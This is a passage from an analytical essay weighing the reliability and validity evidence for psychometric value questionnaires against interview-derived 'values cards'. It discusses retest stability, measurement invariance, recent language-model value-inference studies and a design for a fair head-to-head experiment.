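Hollen then tried to make the lists clearer by adding a short definition to each value, such as "open-minded" after "broadminded". Students' rankings of goals became no more stable, and their rankings of ways of behaving became less stable, with an average correlation of 0.55. He had also replaced some of the values, but of the six ways of behaving that kept the same name in both versions, five became less stable. He suggested that the definitions had made every value sound good, which made it harder to rank any of them near the bottom.

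This is a reason to doubt that detail alone makes cards stable. Liscio and colleagues found that specific descriptions helped readers agree about which values a text expressed, but choosing among one's own values is a different problem. A father may read detailed, appealing descriptions of curiosity and discipline and feel that both are right.

Hollen also found that students changed their minds least about the values at either end of a list. The goal a student had ranked first typically moved by about half a place, while the goal in sixth place moved by two and a half. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since a value in first place can only move down. But *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) found something similar using ratings instead of rankings. Among 2,875 Australian adults, more important values tended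 to be more stable over two years. Personality traits showed no such pattern, so the pattern for values probably isn't just a side effect of how people use the ends of a scale. If the same is true of cards, a second interview should be more likely to reproduce the values that matter a great deal to someone, though a card doesn't record which values those are.

Other inventories have done better over short periods. Hollen cites retest figures of 0.89 after one month and 0.88 after two for the *Study of Values*, an older questionnaire in which people rank answers about their interests. He also describes a study in which 30 students completed it monthly, seven times in all. The average retest correlation was 0.79 for the first four occasions and 0.93 for the last three. People may become clearer about their values with practice, or they may settle into a way of answering, so a high correlation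 on a third or fourth attempt is weaker evidence that the first was reliable.

People's scores change over the years, but much of the ranking between people usually remains. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed 270 people from age 20 to 28. The correlation between people's scores four years apart, averaged over ten values, was 0.69 for the first four years and 0.77 for the next four. These are *rank-order* correlations, which are high if the people who scored highest on a value the first time also did so the second time, even if everyone came to care more about security, for example.

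An observed correlation of 0.77 also implies a reliability of at least 0.77, if the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and the questionnaire is equally reliable both times. Under those assumptions, the attenuation formula makes the observed correlation equal to the true one multiplied by the reliability, and the true correlation can't exceed 1. This minimum is higher than the average alpha of any of the older questionnaires, which supports defenders' claim that alpha understates the reliability of short scales about broad topics. As with any retest, though, the reliable part of the scores could include a lasting bias.

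Adolescents' scores are less stable. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2025), Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues gave the revised questionnaire to 465 students between the ages of 15 and 18. Over three years, the correlations ranged from 0.30 (freedom to determine one's own actions) to 0.56 (complying with rules). It's plausible that teenagers really change their minds about freedom, but scores for the narrower values are also noisier, and the correlations don't separate the two explanations.

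The same study compared each student's whole profile of 19 values over time. The average correlation was 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 when the researchers counted only what distinguished a student from the others. Nearly everyone puts caring for friends and family above power over other people, so even two strangers' profiles will look fairly similar. A test of repeated cards would need the same correction, or popular cards would make the method look more stable than it is.

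Major events don't necessarily change the scores much. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two waves of answers for four broad values, with averages that hardly changed. *Measuring the four higher-order values in Schwartz's theory* reports one-year correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 for a 17-item questionnaire in a large panel study.

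### Do related values go together?

Schwartz's theory predicts how scores on different values should relate. It arranges values in a circle, where neighbours express compatible motives and opposites conflict. Stimulation (excitement and novelty) lies next to hedonism and roughly opposite security, so people who care more than average about stimulation should tend to care more about hedonism and less about security.

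To test this, researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of centred values. They then use *multidimensional scaling*, which places each value as a point on a map so that values with higher correlations are closer together. If the theory is right, the points should form a circle in the predicted order.

When Schwartz and Cieciuch gave their 49 groups equal weight and combined the data, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order around a circle. There are more than three quadrillion possible orders, so this wasn't luck. But part of the order was close to guaranteed, because some neighbouring values are two versions of the same value, such as power over people and power over resources.

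The researchers then rotated each group's map to match the combined one as closely as possible, and compared the positions along each dimension with Tucker's phi:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the position of value $i$ on the group's map and $b_i$ is its position on the combined map. Identical maps have a phi of 1, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which separates personal values from social ones. On the second, which mostly separates growth from self-protection, 40 groups matched, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85, which counts as a clear mismatch.

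The circle is less clear in individual samples. Schwartz reports that all 19 values were separate on the map in 65% of 90 samples. In 89%, at least 17 were separate and at most one neighbouring pair was mixed together. Many of these samples had only 150 to 300 people, and larger samples usually give clearer results.

Changes over time provide another test. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which conflicting values tended to change in opposite directions, and compatible values in the same direction. Someone who came to care more about novelty, for instance, would tend to care less about security. Centring the scores forces some values down when others go up, but it doesn't determine which ones.

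This is good evidence that the questionnaires measure related motives rather than 19 separate reactions to sentences. It's weaker evidence that people act on those motives, since ideals they don't act on could form the same circle. Klingefjord and colleagues' definition doesn't predict which values one person should hold together, so cards have no equivalent test.

### Do the questions work in other countries?

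Two people can care equally about tradition and still answer a question about it differently because of how it sounds in their languages. Researchers check for this by testing *measurement invariance*. They assume that a person's answer $x$ to an item depends on how much she holds the value, $V$:

$$x = \tau + \lambda V + \varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, $\tau$ is the answer we would expect from someone for whom $V$ is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is error. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

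- *Configural* invariance holds if the same items belong to the same values in every country.
- *Metric* invariance also requires the same $\lambda$ everywhere. Researchers can then compare how values relate to other things, such as whether tradition is linked to religious attendance more strongly in Poland than in Japan.
- *Scalar* invariance also requires the same $\tau$. Without it, a higher average in Poland might mean that Poles care more about tradition, or that the Polish sentence is easier to agree with.

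Schwartz and Cieciuch tested neighbouring values together, in four batches. Three batches showed configural and metric invariance. The batch covering achievement and power showed neither until the researchers allowed for extra similarity within two pairs of items, and even then it only came close to metric invariance. They chose this adjustment after seeing where the model failed, so it should be confirmed with another dataset.

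Scalar invariance failed for every batch. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, requiring the same $\tau$ in all groups reduced fit by 0.07 to 0.12. The researchers would have accepted a reduction of 0.01. They therefore warn against comparing average scores between the 49 groups.

The 21-item version, which the European Social Survey uses, had also failed the same test earlier. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) explains that researchers using this version could separate only seven values, and even those didn't reach scalar invariance.

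Defenders answer that exact equality across 49 groups is an extreme demand. Comparing Sweden with Finland doesn't require all 49 to match, and a smaller set of countries may pass. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, tested an earlier questionnaire for the 19 values in eight countries, and about half of the values reached at least partial scalar invariance in most of the countries. Researchers can also use approximate tests that allow $\tau$ to vary slightly. These are good replies when researchers test the countries they want to compare, but they don't justify ranking nations without running the test.

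Some evidence suggests that the questionnaire also works less well in poorer countries. The model for achievement and power fitted better in countries with higher scores on the Human Development Index, with a correlation of 0.55. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who face scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. But the pattern could also arise because researchers developed and refined the questionnaire mostly in richer countries. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinese version measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people.

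All these questions are still open for cards. For example, nobody has checked whether a Ghanaian and an American with the same card would attend to the same things.

### Do the scores match what others see and what people do?

The evidence so far relies on what people say about themselves. Researchers can also ask people who know them. In early work, Vernon and Allport compared scores on their *Study of Values* with judges' ratings of the same people and with people's ratings of themselves. Hollen reports correlations from 0.06 to 0.69. Vernon and Allport blamed the low ones on the raters, who weren't familiar with abstract categories such as "theoretical" and "economic" values.

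That explanation is convenient but somewhat persuasive. A friend may not know how "theoretical" you are but still know that you would rather read about astronomy than go shopping, so concrete portraits should make it easier to judge a friend's values. Even so, friends mostly see behaviour. A colleague could confirm that a teacher phrases things carefully, but would find it harder to say whether she does so out of honesty or fear of her boss.

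Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's scores on Schwartz's ten original values with how often they did things that express each value, as reported by themselves and by partners or peers. Most values were related to the matching behaviour. The link was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

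They suggested that social norms explain much of the difference. Most people help a friend who is moving house, whether or not benevolence is among their most important values, because friends expect it. Few people feel pressure to go skydiving, so those who do it probably like excitement. If this is right, a weak link with behaviour doesn't always mean a questionnaire has measured the value badly. The same problem should affect cards, so a researcher testing them should avoid choices where nearly everyone feels obliged to do the same thing.

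Schwartz's theory also predicts how a behaviour should correlate with every value on the circle, and a match to that whole pattern is less likely to be accidental than a single correlation. The correlation should be highest for one value and fall steadily in both directions around the circle to the opposite value. Schwartz gives the example of religiosity, with the highest correlation for tradition and the lowest for hedonism. A more recent meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, uses this approach to compare the motives behind prosocial behaviour, such as helping, with those behind antisocial behaviour.

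The link with helping and harming seems to hold widely for some values. Joyal-Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, analysed four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. People more focused on others, including those with more socially focused values, generally scored higher on prosocial outcomes and lower on antisocial ones. People more focused on themselves tended to score higher on both, though the link with prosocial outcomes varied a lot between countries. However, the outcomes include attitudes as well as behaviour, and people can approve of generosity without giving money away.

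Critics also object that much of the research relies on people's own reports of what they did. Someone who wants to seem kind can say that she resembles the portrait of a kind person and that she often helps her neighbours, and the two answers will correlate whether or not she has ever helped anyone. The best reply is the ratings by partners and peers, because they come from someone else. They don't fully answer the objection, since a partner who has heard her describe herself as kind for years may rate her accordingly.

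The other objection is that values poorly predict what someone will do on a given occasion. *Perceived significant others' values* reports that in earlier research the link with behaviour is "far from stable", and that both immediate circumstances and the wider society can strengthen or weaken it. Defenders can accept this, since values should predict an average over many acts better than any single one. Schwartz and Cieciuch add that behaviour depends on trade-offs, and recommend measuring the values that oppose an action as well as those that favour it. Someone may care about adventure and still turn down a job abroad because she cares more about security.

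According to these replies, inventories are more useful for explaining how people tend to behave than for predicting what they will do next. Cards are meant to apply to narrower choices, so they could plausibly predict better, but this would need to be tested.

### How much can a general item tell us?

Suppose two fathers score equally high on self-direction of thought, which Schwartz defines as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. When their sons won't do their homework, one father looks for signs of what makes his son curious. The other looks for gaps in his son's reading and arithmetic, because he thinks a boy without those skills won't be free to pursue his ideas later. The questionnaire doesn't measure this difference, although most of what we would want to know about how the fathers will act depends on it.

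Schwartz answers that he left out context deliberately because he wanted to measure what people care about across situations. Researchers can change the instructions to ask about one situation. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* (2019) tried this with 52 sociology students in Austria and 61 in South Africa. The students answered the usual questionnaire, then answered it again with their home life in mind, and two weeks later with university in mind. The researchers concluded that people have a common set of values but order them somewhat differently depending on the context.

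The new instructions only partly answer this. They can show that someone cares more about tradition at home than at university, but not what they look for there when they act on it. A researcher could write portraits about homework, such as one of a father who watches for what makes his son curious, and some of them would resemble cards. She would have to know in advance which policies to include, though, and an interview could help her find them. She could then measure the results with the usual tools, including alpha and retests.

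The inventories' general items also avoid one source of error that cards have, because a researcher can compare two people's answers without a reader or language model interpreting them first.

### The two records side by side

| Type of evidence | Value inventories | Values cards |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' endorsement | Not part of the usual tests, since people rate portraits and not a description of themselves | 89.1% felt well represented, and 95% felt well represented by a merged card |
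| Agreement between readers | Not needed, because a fixed key turns answers into scores | Not measured |
| Internal consistency | Average alpha of 0.70 for 19 values in 49 groups, but only 0.47 for humility | No repeated items, and nobody has tested whether the policies on a card go together |
| Same result after weeks | 0.65 after seven weeks for early Rokeach lists, and 0.88 to 0.89 after one or two months for the *Study of Values* | Not measured |
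| Same result after years | 0.69 and 0.77 over four years in young adults, and 0.30 to 0.56 over three years in adolescents | Not measured |
| Predicted structure | Circle in the predicted order in combined data, with all 19 values separate in 65% of samples | No comparable prediction |
| Same meaning across countries | Mostly supported for comparing correlations, but not for comparing averages across all 49 groups | Not tested outside the United States |
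| Agreement with other people's reports | 0.06 to 0.69 in early work on the *Study of Values* | Not measured |
| Links with behaviour | Strong for stimulation and tradition, weak for benevolence and three others, often with self-reported behaviour | Not measured |
| Detail about a particular choice | Little, though researchers can add a context to the instructions | A list of criteria for one kind of choice, but nobody has checked its accuracy |

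## Do conversations and questionnaires agree about the same person?

Nobody appears to have given the same people both a card interview and a value inventory, so the existing evidence can't show whether the two methods would describe a person in the same way. Two studies from January 2026 come closest. One compares a questionnaire with casual chat, and the other compares a questionnaire with choices in everyday situations.

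### A month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat with Day, a companion chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to act like a close human friend and didn't mention values. Participants had to complete eight sessions of at least five minutes, but on average they chatted for 3.3 hours in total, over about three and a half weeks. They also answered the 57 questions of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, for which the researchers allowed 20 minutes. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used each person's chats to answer the same questions on that person's behalf.

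Across the 19 values, the model's scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. The model matched the person's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, and real answers bunch together, which makes this even more likely. For self-direction of thought, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but its weighted kappa (a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close answers) was only 0.01. Nearly everyone says they like to form their own views, so a model can get close by guessing high for everybody. Weighted kappa averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values and was highest for humility, at 0.48.

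Yun and colleagues offer the 0.58 only as a description of their sample and don't explain exactly how they calculated it. If it compares whole profiles, part of it comes from priorities that most people share. They could estimate how much by correlating the model's answers for one participant with another participant's questionnaire. If those mismatched pairs correlated at 0.45, the chats would have added little information about individuals to the model's answers.

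The model also overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, though the researchers don't report by how much. They suspect it picked up this tendency in training. The topics of conversation may have contributed too, since people who tell a friend about their week describe many of their own decisions and seldom explain their family's customs. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. Another man rated being wealthy 5, and the model again gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

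The model's answers were slightly more internally consistent than the participants', with a median alpha of 0.78 against 0.72. But alpha only measures whether answers to similar questions go together. Suppose the model infers from a few messages that Ben cares little about security and Maria cares a lot. It will probably give low answers to all three security questions for Ben and high ones for Maria, and alpha would be just as high if someone had accidentally swapped their chats. Something like this may have happened with face (protecting one's public image) and the security of society, where the model's alphas were 0.78 and 0.79 but its kappas were 0.07 and 0.08. The policies on a card could likewise fit together well only because one model wrote them all.

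Participants later compared two unlabelled charts of their values. Fifteen preferred the one from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. A split at least this favourable to the questionnaire would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The chats had also taken roughly ten times as long as the questionnaire. But some participants may have recognised their own answers, and some of those who chose the model's chart had good reasons to distrust the questionnaire. One had misread several questions, and another thought Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of the scale.

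Another part of the study shows that value scores can carry information about a person. A model wrote answers to questions such as what the wealthy owe society, and participants rated how much each answer was like them on a scale from 1 to 6, without knowing how the model had produced it. Answers based on a participant's questionnaire scores averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, while answers based on random scores averaged between 3.4 and 3.7. Familiar phrasing can't explain the gap, because the model had none of the participant's own words in either case, and the Barnum effect alone wouldn't produce it. Answers based on the chats were rated about as highly as those based on the questionnaire, or slightly higher.

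All these results come from 20 people whom the researchers found through their own networks. Their average age was 23, and many were students or had just started a career. We can't tell whether a model would do better or worse with a 60-year-old who talks mostly about her church.

A similar experiment on personality found comparable agreement. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot and then fill in a standard 50-item questionnaire. For the five traits, scores from the two methods correlated at 0.38 to 0.58. Participants still rated the accuracy of both sets of results at about 4 out of 5.

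They were probably too generous to at least one method. If two measures each correlate at 0.9 with the truth, they must correlate with each other at no less than

$$0.9 \times 0.9 - \sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.9^2)} = 0.62$$

All five correlations were below this, though each is imprecise because it is based on 33 people. Either the conversations or the questionnaire fell short of 0.9, or they weren't measuring quite the same thing.

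### Choices in everyday scenarios

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared people's questionnaire answers with their choices instead. They created VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one, a separated mother learns that her ex-partner is taking their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle, or remind her ex of the family traditions they agreed to uphold. Language models wrote the four options, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values.

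The researchers recruited 55 people who were born and lived in the United States, and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. They first answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then chose what to do in about 110 scenarios. Five scenarios appeared twice, with the options in a different order, and people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Random guessing would match 25% of the time, so the kappa is about 0.59. Since both answers came from the same session, some people may have remembered their first choice.

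The correlation between questionnaire values and chosen values was 0.41. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, and conclude that the values people declare correspond only weakly to the values they express in decisions.

But the 0.41 seems to be a correlation between the group's average questionnaire profile and its average pattern of choices, not between each person's own answers and choices. If so, it is based on just ten values, and the true correlation could be anything from weakly negative to strongly positive. It would also tell us little about individuals. Suppose the option expressing security usually sounds timid. Everyone will then choose it less often than the questionnaires would suggest, which lowers the correlation between the averages. But people who care more about security than others do could still choose it more often than others do, and the questionnaire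 would then be a good guide to how people differ.

Ten language models also went through the scenarios, and their average pattern of choices correlated with the human one at 0.99. The researchers take this as a sign that the models match human decisions, but it could also mean that some options sound like better advice to nearly everyone, whatever their values.

Inconsistent answers can't easily explain the low figure either, because random slips mostly cancel out when researchers average 47 people's answers. They would matter much more when comparing individuals. Each person saw each value as an option only about 43 times, so the researchers calculate that they can estimate how often someone chooses it only to within about 15 percentage points. They have published their raw results, so anyone could calculate the individual correlations and correct them for this noise.

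The scenarios also wouldn't reveal what a person attends to when choosing, which is what a card is meant to record. One mother might propose a meeting because she watches for anything that could unsettle her son, and another because she watches whether her ex keeps his word. Both would get the same score for that question.

### Could both descriptions be right?

Sometimes a conversation and a questionnaire disagree because one of them is wrong. The participant who misread the questions got an inaccurate questionnaire profile, and the model wrongly inferred a man's attitude to wealth from what he said about his lunch in his chats.

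But a conversation and a questionnaire can also both be right about different things. When the man who had rated his country's security 5 out of 6 read that the model had scored it low because he never talked about it, he said, "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues worry that he was deferring to a fluent explanation, and he may have been. But what he said is also consistent with his rating. He may think a secure country is very important and still never consider it when making a choice. Security should then score high on a questionnaire and be absent from a card for any of his ordinary choices. Another participant rated caring for nature 5 and got a 2 from the model. She said she did care a lot but wasn't doing much about it.

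There is also direct evidence that people express different values in different relationships. For *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat histories from 18 people and had a language model score every conversation for Schwartz's ten values. Using only the scores, they could match a conversation to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing, which for someone with four relationships would mean being right 40% of the time instead of 25%. Before seeing any results, participants also wrote down the differences they saw between their relationships, and their answers tended to agree with the model's. Part of the effect may come from subject matter, since people discuss deadlines with colleagues and holidays with friends. But a single general profile would miss these differences even if it averaged them perfectly.

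If general priorities and criteria within a choice are different things, agreement with a questionnaire is a poor test of a card. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), researchers usually validate new questions about values by checking how well they correlate with established measures. That makes sense for a new questionnaire about the same ten values, but a card that could be worked out from someone's questionnaire scores would add nothing to them. If a card had no relation to the scores, we would need a third source of information to tell whether it was a discovery or nonsense.

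### Should cards have to meet psychometric standards?

Psychologists distinguish between *nomothetic* research, which compares people on common scales, and *idiographic* research, which describes one person in their own terms. Inventories are nomothetic, so Nina's score for tradition gets its meaning from comparison with other people's scores. Her card about quiet restaurants is closer to a short biography, and a defender of cards could argue that psychometric standards were not meant for descriptions of that kind.

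Cards have no scores, so alpha and rank-order correlations don't apply to them. A second card that differs from the first isn't necessarily an error, just as two good biographies of the same woman can focus on different episodes without either being false.

Applying the standards anyway could do harm. People who design questionnaires tend to drop items that few respondents endorse or that don't correlate with the rest. A card like Embodied Authenticity might describe a few people extremely well, but it would be among the first dropped. Enough rounds of this would turn the cards into another inventory, containing only policies that most people recognise.

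On the other side of the argument, a description of one person can still be false. Suppose a man believes that a brand of soap gives him a rash, though perhaps nobody else reacts to it. His doctor can find out whether he's right without a scale of soap sensitivity or a sample of other patients. She can give him that soap and an identical-looking one in random order, without telling him which is which, and look at his skin. A researcher can test Nina's card in much the same way, by varying how quiet the restaurants are and recording what Nina chooses.

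Checking whether Nina's card describes her in particular also requires trying it on other diners, because it might fit them all equally well.

The way Klingefjord and colleagues use cards further weakens the comparison with biographies. When five people share a canonical card, the researchers are claiming that those five are alike in some respect. This claim describes people in common terms, and it could be wrong in all the ways a questionnaire score could be.

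The defenders seem to be right about alpha and common scales, but this rules out only a few tests of the cards. It is still fair to ask, for a single person, whether independent readers find the same value, whether it comes up again in a second interview and whether it helps to predict choices.

How strict to be probably depends on what the card is for. If Nina reads hers to think about what she wants from her friendships, it may be enough that she finds it useful, even if a card made next month would be different. If a company trains a chatbot on a graph built from hundreds of cards, mistakes in the cards affect users who never saw one and had no chance to object.

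### What would a fair contest look like?

A comparison can easily favour one method by accident. Matching cards against questionnaire scores assumes the questionnaire is correct, and asking people which description they prefer favours flattering descriptions. Existing studies also have unbalanced designs. Yun and colleagues had far more hours of chat than of questionnaire, and participants in the personality experiment always had their conversations first. A fairer comparison would give the same people both methods for equal time, then test how well each description predicts their later choices.

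For example, a researcher could recruit 600 parents of school-age children. Each parent would have a 20-minute card interview and a 20-minute questionnaire session, a week apart and in random order. In the interview, the parent would describe what they attend to when homework becomes a problem, not what ChatGPT should consider. The researcher would use the draft written from that parent's own interview.

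The cards are about homework and the usual questionnaire isn't, which gives the cards an advantage unrelated to conversation. To separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the conversation, half the parents answer the standard questionnaire's 57 portraits. The other half answer the 21 portraits from a shorter version and 36 new ones about homework, such as one of a mother who looks for what her child already understands. The ideas for the new portraits come from interviews with other parents.

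A month later, everyone makes 40 new decisions about homework and 40 about work, money and friendship. The people who write these decisions haven't seen any cards or scores. A few decisions appear twice to show how consistently the parents choose. For two weeks, parents also note each evening what they did when a child got stuck, because it's easier to be patient in a hypothetical scenario than with a real child late in the evening.

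The two kinds of description also need equally good predictors, such as a statistical model for numbers and a human reader or language model for a list of policies. The researcher could try several predictors for each method on one group of parents, then use the best one for each method on the rest. Both methods would start from the same demographic information, so that the comparison measures only how much each method improves prediction beyond it.

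Parents whose card and questionnaire predict different choices would be the most informative. Suppose a father's card describes looking for signs of curiosity, but his questionnaire ranks following rules far above self-direction. If his son wants to finish taking a radio apart before starting his worksheet, the card predicts that the father will let him, and the questionnaire predicts that he won't. The researcher can count which is right more often.

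If the two methods make different predictions for 30% of the homework decisions, and the true advantage of one over the other varies between parents with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 300 parents would give an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of a little over two percentage points. The researcher would need somewhat more than 600 parents in total, because she uses some only to choose the predictors.

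| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cards predict homework decisions better, and the standard questionnaire predicts the other decisions better | The methods measure different things, and each works best in its own range |
| Cards predict both kinds of decision better | The interview picks up general priorities that the questionnaire misses |
| The homework portraits predict homework decisions as well as cards do | The advantage of cards comes from asking about a particular choice, not from the conversation |
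| The standard questionnaire predicts homework decisions as well as cards do | The extra detail on cards doesn't affect what these parents choose |
| Neither method improves on demographics | Both descriptions miss what guides these decisions, or the decisions depend mostly on circumstances |

If the two methods predicted equally well, the questionnaire would be more practical because it is cheaper. A card could still be more useful to a tutor who wants to know what to look for when the child gets stuck.
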